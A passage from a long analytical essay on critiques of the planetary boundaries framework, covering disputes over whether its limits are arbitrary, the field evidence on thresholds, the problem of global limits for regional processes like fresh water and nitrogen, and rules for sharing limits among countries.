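| Plant growth taken by people, 10% | Holocene plant growth | Decline of the living world at 30% | Choosing 10% | Judgement |
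| Untested chemicals, 0% | None existed | Harm from DDT and ozone-destroying gases | Refusing unknown risks | Judgement |

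## Are the limits arbitrary?

Scientists set more than half of the planetary boundaries mainly by judgement, and critics have called the numbers arbitrary from the start. According to Kloor, in *Advancing the Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, *Nature*'s editorial accompanying the 2009 article praised "a creditable attempt" to quantify limits but called most of the exact values and some of the indicators arbitrary. Holly Doremus, a professor of environmental regulation at Berkeley, complained in Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009) of numbers picked "more or less out of thin air".

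The word "arbitrary" covers at least four different charges:

1. No threshold exists, so nothing in nature marks the place where the limit lies.
2. A threshold exists, but nobody can locate it.
3. The people who chose the number followed no stated rule.
4. Another number would have served equally well.

A limit can follow an exact rule and still be arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't match a known threshold. The freshwater boundary, for instance, is set at the 95th percentile of pre-industrial conditions, but nobody has found a threshold there.

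### Processes without a threshold

Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012), in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, argued that most of the limits correspond to nothing in nature. They worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, and published their review just before the UN's Rio+20 conference on sustainable development. They accepted that climate change and ocean acidification have global thresholds, and that ozone depletion partly does. They called a global threshold for phosphorus speculative, and found none for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols or chemical pollution. A stricter limit on any of these six would allow less degradation, but they saw no evidence that the damage changes in kind at the limit.

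Nordhaus and colleagues also thought the choice of processes was arbitrary. Rockström and colleagues had included slow variables because these support the planet's resilience, and Nordhaus and colleagues replied that grazing or fire would qualify for the same reason.

Jonathan Foley, one of the 29 scientists behind the 2009 proposal, told Kloor that the review was "poorly thought out" and offered little new. The second complaint is largely fair, since Rockström and colleagues had already separated processes with global thresholds from those without. Linus Blomqvist, who co-wrote the review, conceded in Scientific American's *Walking the Line* that the original article had raised many of his points. He thought they were worth repeating because some people had received the idea naively.

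The 2009 group set limits for processes that have no global threshold because these processes affect larger boundaries, such as the one for climate, and because they have local tipping points. Rockström argued in Scientific American that a global shift occurs once enough local ecosystems have changed. His argument holds only if each local change makes the next more likely, because otherwise many local changes can add up to a large global total without creating a global threshold.

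Nordhaus and colleagues responded to the point about larger boundaries by arguing that if forests matter because they store carbon, protecting them is one way to stabilise the climate, and people could choose a cheaper one, such as low-carbon energy. This weakens the case for a separate forest limit only to the extent that the limit is meant to protect the climate. Forests also support rainfall and wildlife, and low-carbon energy does not replace those functions.

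#### The dispute over biodiversity

In 2013 Barry Brook and his co-authors questioned whether life on land has a planetary tipping point. In 2018 Montoya, Donohue and Pimm attacked the biodiversity boundary more broadly in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*. They pointed out that Polynesian settlers wiped out so many Hawaiian species about 1,500 years ago that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional even when averaged over a decade. They saw no reason why the loss of species found only on those islands should cause a collapse elsewhere, or why the speed of loss should matter more than its total size.

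Montoya and colleagues wrote that neither theory nor data support any level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop functioning properly. They quoted the 2015 revision's acknowledgement that not every process has a single large-scale threshold, and took it as an admission that the limits are arbitrary. In their view, if the framework also covers gradual change, its limits could be set anywhere.

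Within weeks of the article's online publication, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen responded in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They wrote that they had never claimed a planetary tipping point for biodiversity and that the framework did not require thresholds in the processes it covers. Where a threshold exists, they place the boundary short of it. They also cited a 2013 reply to Brook by Terry Hughes and others, who presented evidence that individual ecosystems can have several stable states. Hughes and his co-authors added that some new research did point to a planetary tipping point for biodiversity.

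The exchange then deteriorated. The boundary scientists replied in a journal in 2018, calling the critique by Montoya and colleagues "vitriolic" and based on a misrepresentation (quoted in Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022, *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*). Montoya and colleagues retorted that nothing validated their concerns more than this response.

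The boundary scientists correctly reply that they never claimed a global threshold for biodiversity. But without a threshold to justify where they put the limit, they need another reason for putting it there, and their reply doesn't include one.

### What the authors wrote in 2009

The 2017 reply fits the 2009 articles process by process, since Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in *Nature* that some processes lack well-defined thresholds.

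Thresholds still supported the argument as a whole. In their longer article, Rockström and colleagues warned that crossing a boundary could be "deleterious or even catastrophic" because it risked triggering abrupt change. In a press release issued through their institutions, they told humanity to stay away from "hard-wired" thresholds. Most of this case would fail if no part of the Earth system had a threshold. The 2009 version of the framework therefore required some thresholds to exist, although the framework never required one for every boundary.

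The phrase "non-negotiable planetary preconditions" is harder to reconcile with the later defence. It suits thresholds, which people cannot negotiate, but not boundaries, whose position depends on how much risk people accept. Steffen, Rockström and Robert Costanza wrote of the planet's "intrinsic, nonnegotiable limits" in a popular article on the framework, *How defining planetary boundaries can transform our approach to growth*. In a shorter version, Dialogue Earth's *Our bounded world*, they called the violation of a boundary "a subjective judgment by humanity" about how close to go to a threshold.

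Nordhaus and colleagues added to the confusion by criticising the claim that *boundaries* exist regardless of people's preferences. Rockström and colleagues had made that claim about *thresholds*.

Even readers who don't dispute the framework have taken it to be about tipping points. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, a 2017 study, describes the concept as dependent on ecological thresholds. According to Mongabay (2021), the framework's founders asked how much people can change the planet before they trigger rapid, catastrophic harm.

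Montoya and colleagues blamed Rockström's talks for some of this. In a 2015 presentation he described the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery as "a very precise tipping point". Their simpler explanation was that landings had averaged about 300,000 tons a year from the late 1880s to the late 1950s, then rose more than threefold in the 1960s, and the stock collapsed. They also cited a 2017 talk, which the boundary scientists dismissed as unrelated to the framework. Talks are a poor guide to a scientific proposal, but many more people hear them than read the definitions in a journal.

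### Searching field studies for thresholds

Ecologists have tested whether thresholds are common in ecosystems. Helmut Hillebrand of the University of Oldenburg led the largest search, published in 2020, with eight colleagues including Montoya and Donohue. They combined 36 meta-analyses, each pooling many earlier studies. These contained 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems responded to warming, fertiliser, species loss, land-use change and other pressures. Each measurement compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one.

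Hillebrand's team arranged the results of each meta-analysis from the weakest pressure to the strongest. If thresholds were common, stronger pressure should push some ecosystems into a new state while others stayed in their old one. The responses would then spread more widely, or even separate into two groups. The team ran a statistical test for each of these patterns, and a third for any change at all.

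| Pattern | Would it indicate a threshold? | Meta-analyses that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Responses change as pressure increases | No, gradual damage has the same effect | 23 of 36 |
| The spread of responses changes | Possibly, if it widens beyond some level | 8 of 36 |
| Responses form two separate groups | Yes, this is the strongest sign | 0 of 36 |

The spread changed in a way consistent with a threshold in only three of the eight cases: mammals after land-use change, corals under warming, and microbial respiration after fertilisation. In the other five, the spread narrowed or widened only under the most extreme pressure.

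The team also found that weak pressure could do serious damage. Even at the lowest levels, responses ranged over more than a fivefold change. Hillebrand and his colleagues concluded that damage mostly grows gradually and varies greatly from place to place, and that probably nobody can quantify a "safe operating space". In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warned that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that slowly lower their idea of a healthy ecosystem.

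These results do not show that thresholds are rare, because the tests could miss them in real ecological data, which vary a great deal. When the team ran the tests on artificial data with known thresholds, the tests found them in clean data, but a moderate amount of random variation made the test for two groups useless.

Hillebrand's team argued that if scientists cannot tell in advance where a threshold lies, any limit based on it remains arbitrary, even a cautious one. This objection does not depend on how many thresholds there are.

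Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied in 2021 that different ecosystems may have thresholds at different levels, so pooling them blurs the pattern. Knowing that a threshold exists can also be useful without knowing exactly where it is. In an experiment with fishing communities in Colombia, that knowledge was enough for people to avoid overusing a shared resource. The four added that a safe limit need not be based on a threshold. Pooled results like Hillebrand's could instead show at what pressure the typical damage becomes unacceptable.

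*Special feature*, the introduction to a 2021 collection of studies based on sediments and other long-term records, describes several cases in which ecosystems reorganised in response to outside pressures. These records are a useful check on experiments, which may miss changes that take centuries. But an ecosystem can also reorganise because the pressure on it changed abruptly, so reorganisation alone does not prove that the ecosystem crossed an internal threshold.

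Norberg and colleagues, who include Hillebrand and Sarah Cornell of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, explain how both camps could be reading their evidence correctly. Supporters of a theory tend to count the cases that confirm it, *n*. Its general importance depends on the proportion

p = n / N

where N is the number of all relevant cases. There are well-documented examples of lakes and coral reefs that changed abruptly, so n is not zero. Hillebrand's team was asking about p. Journals are also more willing to publish a striking shift than a noisy result, which makes n a poor guide to p.

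The experiments concern local communities of plants, animals and microbes. They are relevant to the limits for biodiversity, nutrients and land, but they provide no evidence about whether polar ice sheets have a threshold.

### Numbers without a rule and numbers with rivals

In 2009, Rockström and colleagues' rule was to set each boundary at the low-risk end of its zone of uncertainty, but for some processes they had no rule for finding that zone. Their nitrogen limit was a "first guess", and Doremus called the extinction limit "a complete shot in the dark". Rockström and colleagues were open about this, labelling the boundaries "rough, first estimates only". Doremus objected that people would repeat the numbers without the uncertainty, which is easy to do when an assessment reports how many boundaries the world has crossed.

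Nordhaus and colleagues quote several experts whom *Nature* invited to comment in 2009, who were more concerned about why the limits were set at one number rather than another. Steve Bass called the limit of 15 per cent of land under crops sensible but apparently arbitrary, and asked why it should not be 10 or 20 per cent. Mario Molina, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone depletion, thought the ozone limit "reasonable, but a bit arbitrary". The climate scientist Myles Allen considered the exact carbon dioxide limit beside the point, because any eventual target would require the same action over the next couple of decades.

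Allen's argument applies whenever the world is far past every plausible limit, but it fails close to a boundary. In 2025, for example, whether the ocean's acidity counted as safe depended on a small revision to the baseline.

Extinction illustrates how little can separate one number from another. If species die out at a constant rate r, the share lost after t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

At the boundary of 10 extinctions per million species a year, about 1 per cent of species would disappear in 1,000 years. With a boundary of 3 the loss would be 0.3 per cent, and with a boundary of 30 it would be 3 per cent. There is no known difference in how these three losses would affect the Earth system.

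Nordhaus and colleagues calculated that the world could lose species at the boundary rate for 138,000 years before three-quarters were gone, a common definition of a mass extinction, so they considered the limit extremely precautionary. At ten times that rate it would take about 14,000 years, and at a hundred times about 1,400. The current rate is thought to lie between these two. But ecosystems could suffer badly from the loss of a few important species, so avoiding a mass extinction is a very low standard of safety. Nobody knows how much harm to expect at each extinction rate, so nobody can show that the limit is too strict or too lax.

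### Does a limit permit damage up to it?

William Schlesinger, then president of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, raised another objection in a commentary published with the 2009 article. He wrote that changes in the planet's chemistry should alarm people "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon". Walsh, who quotes him in *Time*, concluded that people could still harm the Earth if they concentrated on upper limits. Montoya and colleagues call this a moral hazard because the phrase "safe operating space" suggests that growth within it does no harm.

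They gave an example from European forestry, where advisers recommended planting resilient species and thinning stands to keep forests away from a tipping point in timber production. The advice endangered old-growth forests, ancient trees and the species that depend on them. It was based on the idea of thresholds, though not on a planetary boundary.

The boundary scientists answered in 2017 that societies must keep up sustainable practices to remain within a limit. After the ozone layer returned to its safe range, governments did not bring back the gases that had damaged it. The scientists also asked why Montoya and colleagues admired the Convention on Biological Diversity's targets of protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea, since meeting a target would also encourage complacency if meeting a limit did.

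This is a good reply to the fear that people will relapse after recovering, but it does not deal with people who have yet to reach the limit. The 2009 land boundary, for instance, left room for large areas of new fields. Later versions are stricter, and the boundary scientists now interpret their limits as ruling out almost any further expansion of farmland.

The convention's 17 per cent target weakens the critics' case more, because it does not correspond to a threshold in nature either. Montoya and colleagues valued that target because officials can define and measure it, whereas nobody can count extinctions reliably as they happen. Their best objection to the biodiversity boundary is therefore that it is hard to use, and a number chosen by agreement would answer that objection if officials could measure it.

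### Limits as reasoned conventions

When the 2023 update appeared, Katherine Richardson compared the planetary boundaries to blood pressure. A reading above 120 over 80 raises the risk of a heart attack without making one certain, so doctors try to lower the pressure. Carbon Brief's *Scientists issue stark warning as Earth passes into danger zone* had described the 2015 boundaries similarly, as early warnings that the planet was approaching a threshold or under strain.

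The comparison with blood pressure is a good answer to the objection that no threshold exists. The risk of heart attack and stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, and no single reading separates healthy people from sick ones. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the systolic pressure they define as high from 140 to 130, while European guidelines kept 140. Both limits are conventions, but they are based on evidence. Doctors have followed large numbers of patients for years and know roughly how much risk each increase adds. They have also run trials to find out whether lowering blood pressure helps.

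The critics come close to accepting limits of this kind. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries* says that any number will be arbitrary because it reflects the outcomes people prefer, and that scientists should make those outcomes explicit. Nordhaus and colleagues were willing to accept 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide as a target for people who want to avoid harmful climate change entirely and on any timescale.

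A conventional limit is reasoned if it has a known relation between exposure and harm, a stated tolerance for risk and a rule for revision. In formal terms, let H(x) be the harm to expect at level x, and let h be the most harm that people will tolerate. The limit is then

B = H⁻¹(h)

Scientists can estimate H, but setting h is a value judgement, and who should make that judgement for the whole planet is a separate problem. The formula works without a threshold, as long as harm increases with exposure. Many limits are about equally good if harm rises slowly, but small changes in the limit matter more as the rise gets steeper.

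Earth system scientists have only one planet and cannot run a trial on it, which puts them in a weaker position than doctors, who can compare patients. But pooled studies of many lakes, forests and reefs could provide an estimate of H for local damage.

The framework's record on revision is mixed. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reply in Nature* (2012), Victor Galaz, Rockström and two colleagues denied that they wanted governments to negotiate "static limits". Boundary scientists have since revised most of the numbers, and they credit outside critics with improving the nitrogen and phosphorus limits. Some limits also change automatically when their inputs change, as the acidification boundary did when its baseline was revised. But there is no general rule, set in advance, for what evidence would justify a new control variable or a different percentage.

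| Limit | Relation between exposure and harm | Tolerated risk | Rule for revision | Reasoned convention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Well studied in lakes and rivers | Water-quality standard | Recalculate from the standard | Mostly |
| Phosphorus on cropland | Well studied in lakes and rivers | Partly stated | Recalculate from damage to fresh water | Mostly |
| Carbon dioxide | Known for warming, uncertain for ice sheets | Low end of the zone, without a probability | Follow the low end of the zone | Mostly |
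| Aragonite | Studied in corals and shellfish | 80% of baseline, chosen subjectively | Follow the baseline | Partly |
| Ozone | Well known for ultraviolet light | 5% loss, without a reason | Follow the baseline | Partly |
| Forest | Modelled for the climate | Unstated | None | Partly |
| Haze | A few eruptions and models | Unstated | None | Weakly |
| Phosphorus reaching the sea | One model of the ancient ocean | Unstated | None | Weakly |
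| Fresh water | None established | A frequency, not a risk of harm | Follow the pre-industrial range | No |
| Extinctions | None established | Unstated | None | No |
| Plant growth taken by people | Only that 30% seems harmful | Unstated | None | No |
| Untested chemicals | Unknown by definition | Zero | Test the chemical | A different kind of rule |

None of the limits fully meets the three conditions. Nitrogen comes closest, if a global total makes sense for a pollutant whose effects are mostly local. Carbon dioxide would come closer if scientists stated what probability of crossing a threshold they consider acceptable.

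The limit on untested chemicals does not fit the test, because it applies where nobody yet knows how exposure relates to harm. Medicines regulators similarly keep an untested drug off the market without needing to know how dangerous it is.

The extinction and plant-growth limits have the weakest basis, because the evidence of damage to the living world, though strong, does not justify either specific number. Scientists could improve them as they did the nitrogen limit, by replacing a guess with a figure calculated from known damage.

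## Global limits for regional processes

The global nitrogen limit is among the best supported in the framework by evidence of harm, but it applies at the wrong scale. Nitrogen does most of its damage in particular rivers, lakes and coastal waters, and nobody can tell from a world total whether a given river receives too much.

### Systemic and summed processes

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Jakarta warms the planet as much as one emitted in Oslo. Climate change is therefore a *systemic* process, meaning its effects depend on total emissions worldwide. Ocean acidification is systemic too, because carbon dioxide also causes it, and so is ozone depletion, because the gases that cause it also spread around the world.

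Water use, forest clearing, nitrogen pollution and extinctions are global mainly in the sense that they occur on every inhabited continent and researchers can add them up. Most of their effects are limited to areas near where they occur.

Let xᵢ be the pressure in region i. The harm from a systemic process depends on the total pressure:

H = h(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

For a summed process, each region has its own relation between pressure and harm:

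H = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Moving carbon dioxide emissions from one region to another leaves H unchanged, but moving water or fertiliser use can change it a great deal, because one region may be well below its limit while another is already past it.

Some processes have both global and local effects. Clearing a forest releases carbon that affects the climate everywhere, but it destroys animals' habitat only where the forest stood. Fertilised soil gives off nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that spreads worldwide, while nitrate from the same field pollutes the nearest river.

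The two sides of the debate broadly agree on which processes are regional. Nordhaus and colleagues found no global threshold for six processes and counted those as regional. In their 2015 revision of the framework, Steffen and colleagues listed five processes with "strong regional operating scales": biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, land, fresh water and aerosols. The two sides disagree about whether damage in many regions can add up to a danger to the whole planet.

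### A dry river within a safe total

Suppose the world had only two river basins. The figures below are invented and give cubic kilometres of water a year.

| | Basin A | Basin B | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Safe consumption | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Actual consumption | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The world consumes less than half the safe total of water. But people in basin A take 45 of the river's 50 cubic kilometres, more than twice the safe amount, and hardly any water reaches the sea. Basin B could safely supply another 145, but this would help basin A only if somebody built a canal or its people imported food grown in B. If a company consumed another 5 in basin A and paid farmers in basin B to save 5, the world total would stay the same and the river in A would run dry.

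### The dispute over fresh water

Maik Heistermann, a hydrologist at the University of Potsdam, argued in *HESS Opinions* (2017) that a planetary limit on freshwater use has this flaw and should be abandoned. He noted that the 2015 revision still classed fresh water as safe, with consumption of 2,600 cubic kilometres a year against a limit of 4,000. He thought the billions of people already short of water might doubt that it was safe. He objected to having a global limit at all and did not dispute either number.

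Overuse of water normally harms the basin where it happens. Heistermann allowed for exceptions, such as canals between basins and the drying of the Aral Sea, which had effects beyond its watershed. But a disaster of that kind could push the planet out of its Holocene state only by changing the climate, and he found no evidence that water use had such an effect. Rockström and colleagues had cited the drying of the Sahel and the possible shift of the Amazon from forest to savanna, but the studies behind those examples did not treat water consumption as a cause.

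Heistermann found no clear answer in research on irrigation either. Some studies found that irrigated fields send moisture downwind and increase rainfall there. Others found that irrigation cools the ground, which stabilizes the air above and reduces local rain. In one simulation, irrigation in West Africa doubled rainfall in the part of the Niger basin upstream of the fields. None of the studies showed water use causing a regional water cycle to collapse. Heistermann added that even if regional collapses could spread across the planet, a single world total could not reflect the different thresholds of all the regions.

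Heistermann also thought the limit was dangerous as a guide to policy, because it implies that saving water in one place makes up for overuse in another. His example was Coca-Cola, which announced in August 2015 that it was close to being "water neutral", meaning that conservation projects around the world would offset the water it used in production. He did not show that Coca-Cola had relied on the planetary boundary, so the case illustrates the reasoning he feared but is not evidence that the framework caused it.

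#### The published replies

The journal published comments from referees and other scientists alongside the article. In his *Interactive comment on “A Planetary Boundary on Freshwater Use is Misleading”* (2017), Rockström replied that fresh water was a slow variable and did not need a planetary tipping point. He denied that the framework had ever suggested offsetting, and pointed out that the 2015 revision described fresh water as a regional process.

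He also wrote that the control variable "has nothing to do with human water use". He and his colleagues had chosen consumption as the best available indicator of how far people had disturbed the water cycle. This defence is surprising, because the variable measures the water people consume. Consumption is also a poor indicator of some disturbances. When people clear a forest, for example, they change evaporation and rainfall without necessarily consuming any river water.

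In two thought experiments, Rockström asked readers to imagine switching off the water cycle, which would destroy the living world, and then gradually restoring it until the Earth system worked again. He argued that there must be a planetary boundary somewhere between those two points. But the same argument would apply to sunlight, and it does not show that danger begins anywhere near a consumption of 4,000 cubic kilometres of water.

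Rockström's other thought experiment is more useful. If people evaporated the world's rivers just before they reached the sea, the rivers would keep flowing inland, but the air would gain an immense amount of water vapour and heat. That could alter the climate, and limits meant to keep rivers flowing might not prevent it. Rockström did not estimate how much evaporation it would take to alter the climate.

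Dieter Gerten of the Potsdam Institute, who helped develop the freshwater boundary, refereed the article. In a comment with the same title, Gerten (2017) accepted that there was no quantitative evidence that regional changes in water could push the whole Earth system out of its present state. He agreed that classing global water use as safe might cause misunderstandings, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to add up regional overuse. But he thought leaving water out of the framework would seriously understate its role, and he invited hydrologists to propose a better measure.

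Heistermann answered that Gerten had presented no new evidence. By then they disagreed more about how to proceed without evidence than about the evidence itself. Gerten was willing to publish a provisional number and improve it, but Heistermann wanted anyone revising the limit to identify the mechanism by which water could destabilise the planet and to state openly what scientists did not know.

### Rain from other countries

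In a comment on the article, another referee, Hubert Savenije of Delft University of Technology, found Heistermann convincing on water consumption but thought he had overlooked the effect of land use on rain (Savenije, 2017). Plants and soils return much of the rain that falls on them to the air, and the wind carries this moisture elsewhere before it falls again. Clearing land in one basin can therefore reduce rainfall in another.

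Savenije compared this process to the multiplier in economics. Let P be the rain that falls on land, O the part that comes directly from the ocean, and ρ the share of P that comes from evaporation on land. Then

P = O + ρP, so P = O / (1 − ρ)

He wrote that large parts of the world, including most of China, get at least 80 per cent of their rain from recycled moisture. In the 2010 study he relied on, he, Ruud van der Ent and others estimated the average for all land at 40 per cent. At that average, each litre of moisture from the ocean produces about 1.67 litres of rain. If land clearing lowered the average to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, each litre would produce 1.43 litres, and rainfall would drop by 14 per cent.

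But clearing land also alters temperatures and winds, which can increase or reduce the moisture that arrives from the ocean. Heistermann cited a 2011 warning by Helge Goessling and Christian Reick that estimates of recycling are not a reliable guide to how rainfall responds when evaporation changes. The share of rain that is recycled shows that regions are connected, but it doesn't measure how much rain a region would lose.

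Moisture recycling is a strong reason to treat forests as more than a local concern, but a weak reason to limit water consumption. Most of the river water that farmers consume evaporates from their fields and can fall as rain elsewhere. A limit on river water would therefore restrict an activity that adds moisture to the air, but would not restrict forest clearing, which usually reduces evaporation. Rockström cited studies in which irrigation can destabilise monsoons, so more evaporation is not always beneficial, but that danger is different from the loss of recycled rain.

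Wang-Erlandsson, Tobian and colleagues, in *A planetary boundary for green water* (2022), proposed that the framework should explicitly cover rain, evaporation and soil moisture on land, which they call green water. They wrote that people now disturb it on a continental to planetary scale. The difference between those scales matters for policy because countries downwind of the Amazon have a direct interest in the rain it supplies, while distant countries are affected mainly through the carbon it stores. An agreement among the countries of one continent might suit the rain better than a global limit.

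### Too much nitrogen and too little

Nitrogen raises a further difficulty because some regions need more of it. Nordhaus and colleagues pointed out that heavy fertiliser use pollutes groundwater and creates oxygen-starved zones along coasts, while in many parts of Africa more fertiliser would bring large benefits. Using less in Africa would not reduce coastal pollution on another continent.

To stay within the nitrogen limit, the world would have to cut the amount it fixes for agriculture by 62 per cent. If every region made the same proportional cut, one that spread 200 kilograms per hectare would still spread 76, while one that spread 10 would be left with less than 4. The heavily fertilised region might still pollute its rivers, and the other would lose harvests it needs.

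*Matching scope, purpose and uses of planetary boundaries science* (Downing, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on this problem. One group of studies found that the world uses more nitrogen and phosphorus than the boundaries allow, but that the excess and the need are in different places. They called for local targets and a redistribution of nutrients, along with changes in diet, waste and recycling. Another study recalculated the nitrogen limit to account for how much nitrogen each person needs in food.

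There is still a case for tracking the global total for nitrogen, because nitrous oxide from fertiliser warms the whole planet and damages the ozone layer wherever farmers spread the fertiliser. Nordhaus and colleagues made an exception for effects on the climate when they called nitrogen a regional problem. However, a limit on greenhouse gases could cover those effects directly, without having to treat all nitrogen alike.

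### What regional limits changed

Steffen and colleagues added regional limits in 2015. They defined regions differently for each process, for example by forest type for land and by river basin for fresh water. For nitrogen and phosphorus, they mapped the farming areas where the excess was concentrated. They wrote that the framework should "complement, not replace or supersede" efforts to solve local and regional problems.

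For rivers, they limited withdrawals to a share of the average monthly flow, from 25 per cent in dry months to 55 per cent in wet ones. Under such a limit, basin A in the earlier example would count as overused, however much water remained in basin B.

This is a clear improvement, but it makes the global limit largely redundant. If every basin stays within its own limit, the world total cannot exceed the sum of those limits, which is 220 cubic kilometres in the example. A global limit of 220 therefore adds no protection, and a lower one needs a separate justification, such as an effect on the climate.

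The sum of local limits can also be very uncertain. In 2013 Gerten and others added up how much water people could take from the world's rivers without harming ecosystems, and got a limit of between 1,100 and 4,500 cubic kilometres a year. The estimated consumption of 2,600 was more than twice the lower figure but well below the upper one. Heistermann complained that the 2015 revision kept the old global limit without explaining why it had not used such a sum.

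Steffen and colleagues justified their regional limits by the need to understand how the whole Earth system works. Heistermann replied in 2017 that they had not shown that exceeding a basin's limit would cause an abrupt regional change, or that such changes could build up to a planetary one. *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, a 2020 review by the governance researchers Biermann and Kim, found that scientists still did not know whether regional tipping points could lead to global transitions.

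#### The share of disturbed land

In 2023 Richardson and colleagues replaced the limit on water consumption with one on the share of land where streamflow or soil moisture is outside its past range. The new limit is much closer to the purpose Rockström gave for the water limit in 2017.

It also rules out the kind of offsetting in the two-basin example, because researchers compare each place with its own past. If the basins had equal areas and only A were outside its range, half of the world's land would count as disturbed. Unused water in basin B would not reduce that share, which is far above the current limit of 12.9 per cent for streamflow.

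Other trade-offs remain possible. If people restored one area and dried out another of the same size, the total would not change. A river just below its usual range also counts the same as one that has run dry, and unusually wet land counts the same as unusually dry land.

In *Regionally divergent drivers behind transgressions of the freshwater change planetary boundary* (2026), Virkki, Andersen and colleagues used computer models to separate the effects of climate change from those of direct human activities such as water use and land clearing. Between 2010 and 2019, streamflow was outside its past range on an average of 22.6 per cent of the land. The figure would have been 19.3 per cent with climate change alone and 13.5 per cent with direct human activities alone.

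Most of the crossing therefore comes from climate change, a systemic process. The freshwater limit has become more global in that sense, but the result is not evidence that water use in one basin harms another, the claim Heistermann disputed. Water managers also cannot bring the world back within the limit on their own, because climate change would have put streamflow over it even if water and land use had stayed as they were in 1901.

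Virkki and colleagues also divided the world into 1,280 regions, and their maps are more useful to a water manager than the total. Climate change has made much of the far north wetter, while direct human activities are a strong cause of low rivers in India, Central Asia and the western United States. In parts of India and Central Asia, climate change may even add a little water in some seasons, but the effects of water and land use outweigh it, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Human activities accelerate changes in the freshwater cycle* (2026). Opposite effects can cancel out on the maps, so a region where people have built large dams or cleared forests may look undisturbed.

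Regional limits and the new measure largely answer the objection that a global total can hide local damage, provided that people look at the maps as well as the total. They do not answer the objection about causes, because the link between disturbed land and danger to the planet is still an assumption, though moisture recycling gives it some support within continents. Virkki and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for harm are uncertain and can vary.

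### Dividing a limit among countries and companies

No world authority manages water or fertiliser, so anyone who wants governments and companies to respect a global limit has to divide it among them. Downing and colleagues found 224 publications that engaged closely with the planetary boundaries framework, and about a third tried to apply it below the global level.

Zipper, Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating the Water Planetary Boundary With Water Management From Local to Global*, describe the usual method. Researchers take the global limit, allocate a share of it to a country or company, and compare that share with what the country or company actually uses. If B is the global limit, pᵢ the population of country i and wᵢ the weight that a rule gives to each of its people, the country's share is

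Bᵢ = B × wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Giving every person the same weight divides the global nitrogen limit of 62 million tonnes equally among 8.2 billion people, or about 7.6 kilograms each. The world now uses about 20 kilograms per person.

Other rules set the weights differently. A rule based on past use gives more to people in countries that have used a lot. One based on need gives more to people with poor soils, and one based on capacity gives less to people in rich countries, because they can more easily afford to change how they farm and eat.

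The table applies these rules to two imaginary countries. Country A is rich, has fertile soil and uses 40 kilograms of nitrogen per person. Country B is poor, has exhausted soil and uses 4 kilograms per person. The need rule assumes that people in A need a third less than the world average and people in B a third more. The capacity rule gives people in A half the average share and people in B one and a half times the average. These weights are illustrative.

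| Rule | Country A (kg per person) | Country B (kg per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | 40 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Past use | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Need | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Capacity | 3.8 | 11.3 |

All four rules keep to the same global limit, but country A's share varies fourfold between them and country B's more than sevenfold. Under equal shares, A would have to cut its use by 81 per cent, while B could almost double its own. If shares were based on past use, B would have to cut its already low use by more than half. Scientists can provide the figures for population and use, but choosing a rule is an ethical and political decision.

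Equal per-person shares are the most common way to divide a global limit among countries. Zipper and colleagues see a serious flaw in them, because they ignore both local water conditions and people's ability to respond to environmental problems. The same flaw affects nitrogen, since two countries could use exactly their shares and put very different burdens on their rivers. The Netherlands has about 500 people per square kilometre, so a share of 7.6 kilograms per person would amount to 38 kilograms per hectare. In Australia, the same share would amount to about 0.3 kilograms per hectare.

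This problem does not arise for carbon dioxide, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions wherever they occur. For water and nitrogen, a fair share of the global limit has to be combined with a local limit. Zipper and colleagues propose calculating both, and note that where the local limit is stricter, people would have to act well before using up their global share.

Researchers usually base a company's share of a global limit on an economic measure such as its share of the world market, which favours firms that are already large. If they used revenue alone, a software company would receive the same nitrogen allowance as a food producer with the same revenue.

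Trade complicates the comparison for both countries and companies. A country that imports most of its food uses little fertiliser at home, but farmers elsewhere use fertiliser to grow that food. Counting what people consume, including imports, gives a fuller picture than counting only what they produce.

In *Is Europe living within the limits of our planet?* (2020), the European Environment Agency and the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment compared the environmental effects of Europe's consumption with its share of several global limits. They calculated that share under rules that included equality, need and capability. Europe exceeded its share by a factor of 3.3 for nitrogen, 2 for phosphorus and 1.8 for land. It stayed within its share for fresh water, although parts of southern Europe regularly run short. A European total can hide local shortages, as a global total can.

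## Justice and the authority to set limits

A global limit depends on what people want it to protect, though researchers who divide it among countries take it as given. Warming that leaves the Earth system stable may still bring heat and flooding that ruin millions of lives, so protecting those people requires a stricter limit.

### Safe limits and just limits

The Earth Commission is an international group of scientists hosted by the research network Future Earth. In 2023 Rockström, Joyeeta Gupta, Dahe Qin and 48 colleagues published the commission's main results in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*. They looked for safe limits, which keep the Earth system stable and resilient, and just limits, which keep people from "significant harm". They define significant harm as widespread and severe damage from environmental change that threatens people's existence or cannot be reversed, such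 as the loss of lives, livelihoods, homes or food supplies. Where the two limits differ, they recommend the stricter one.

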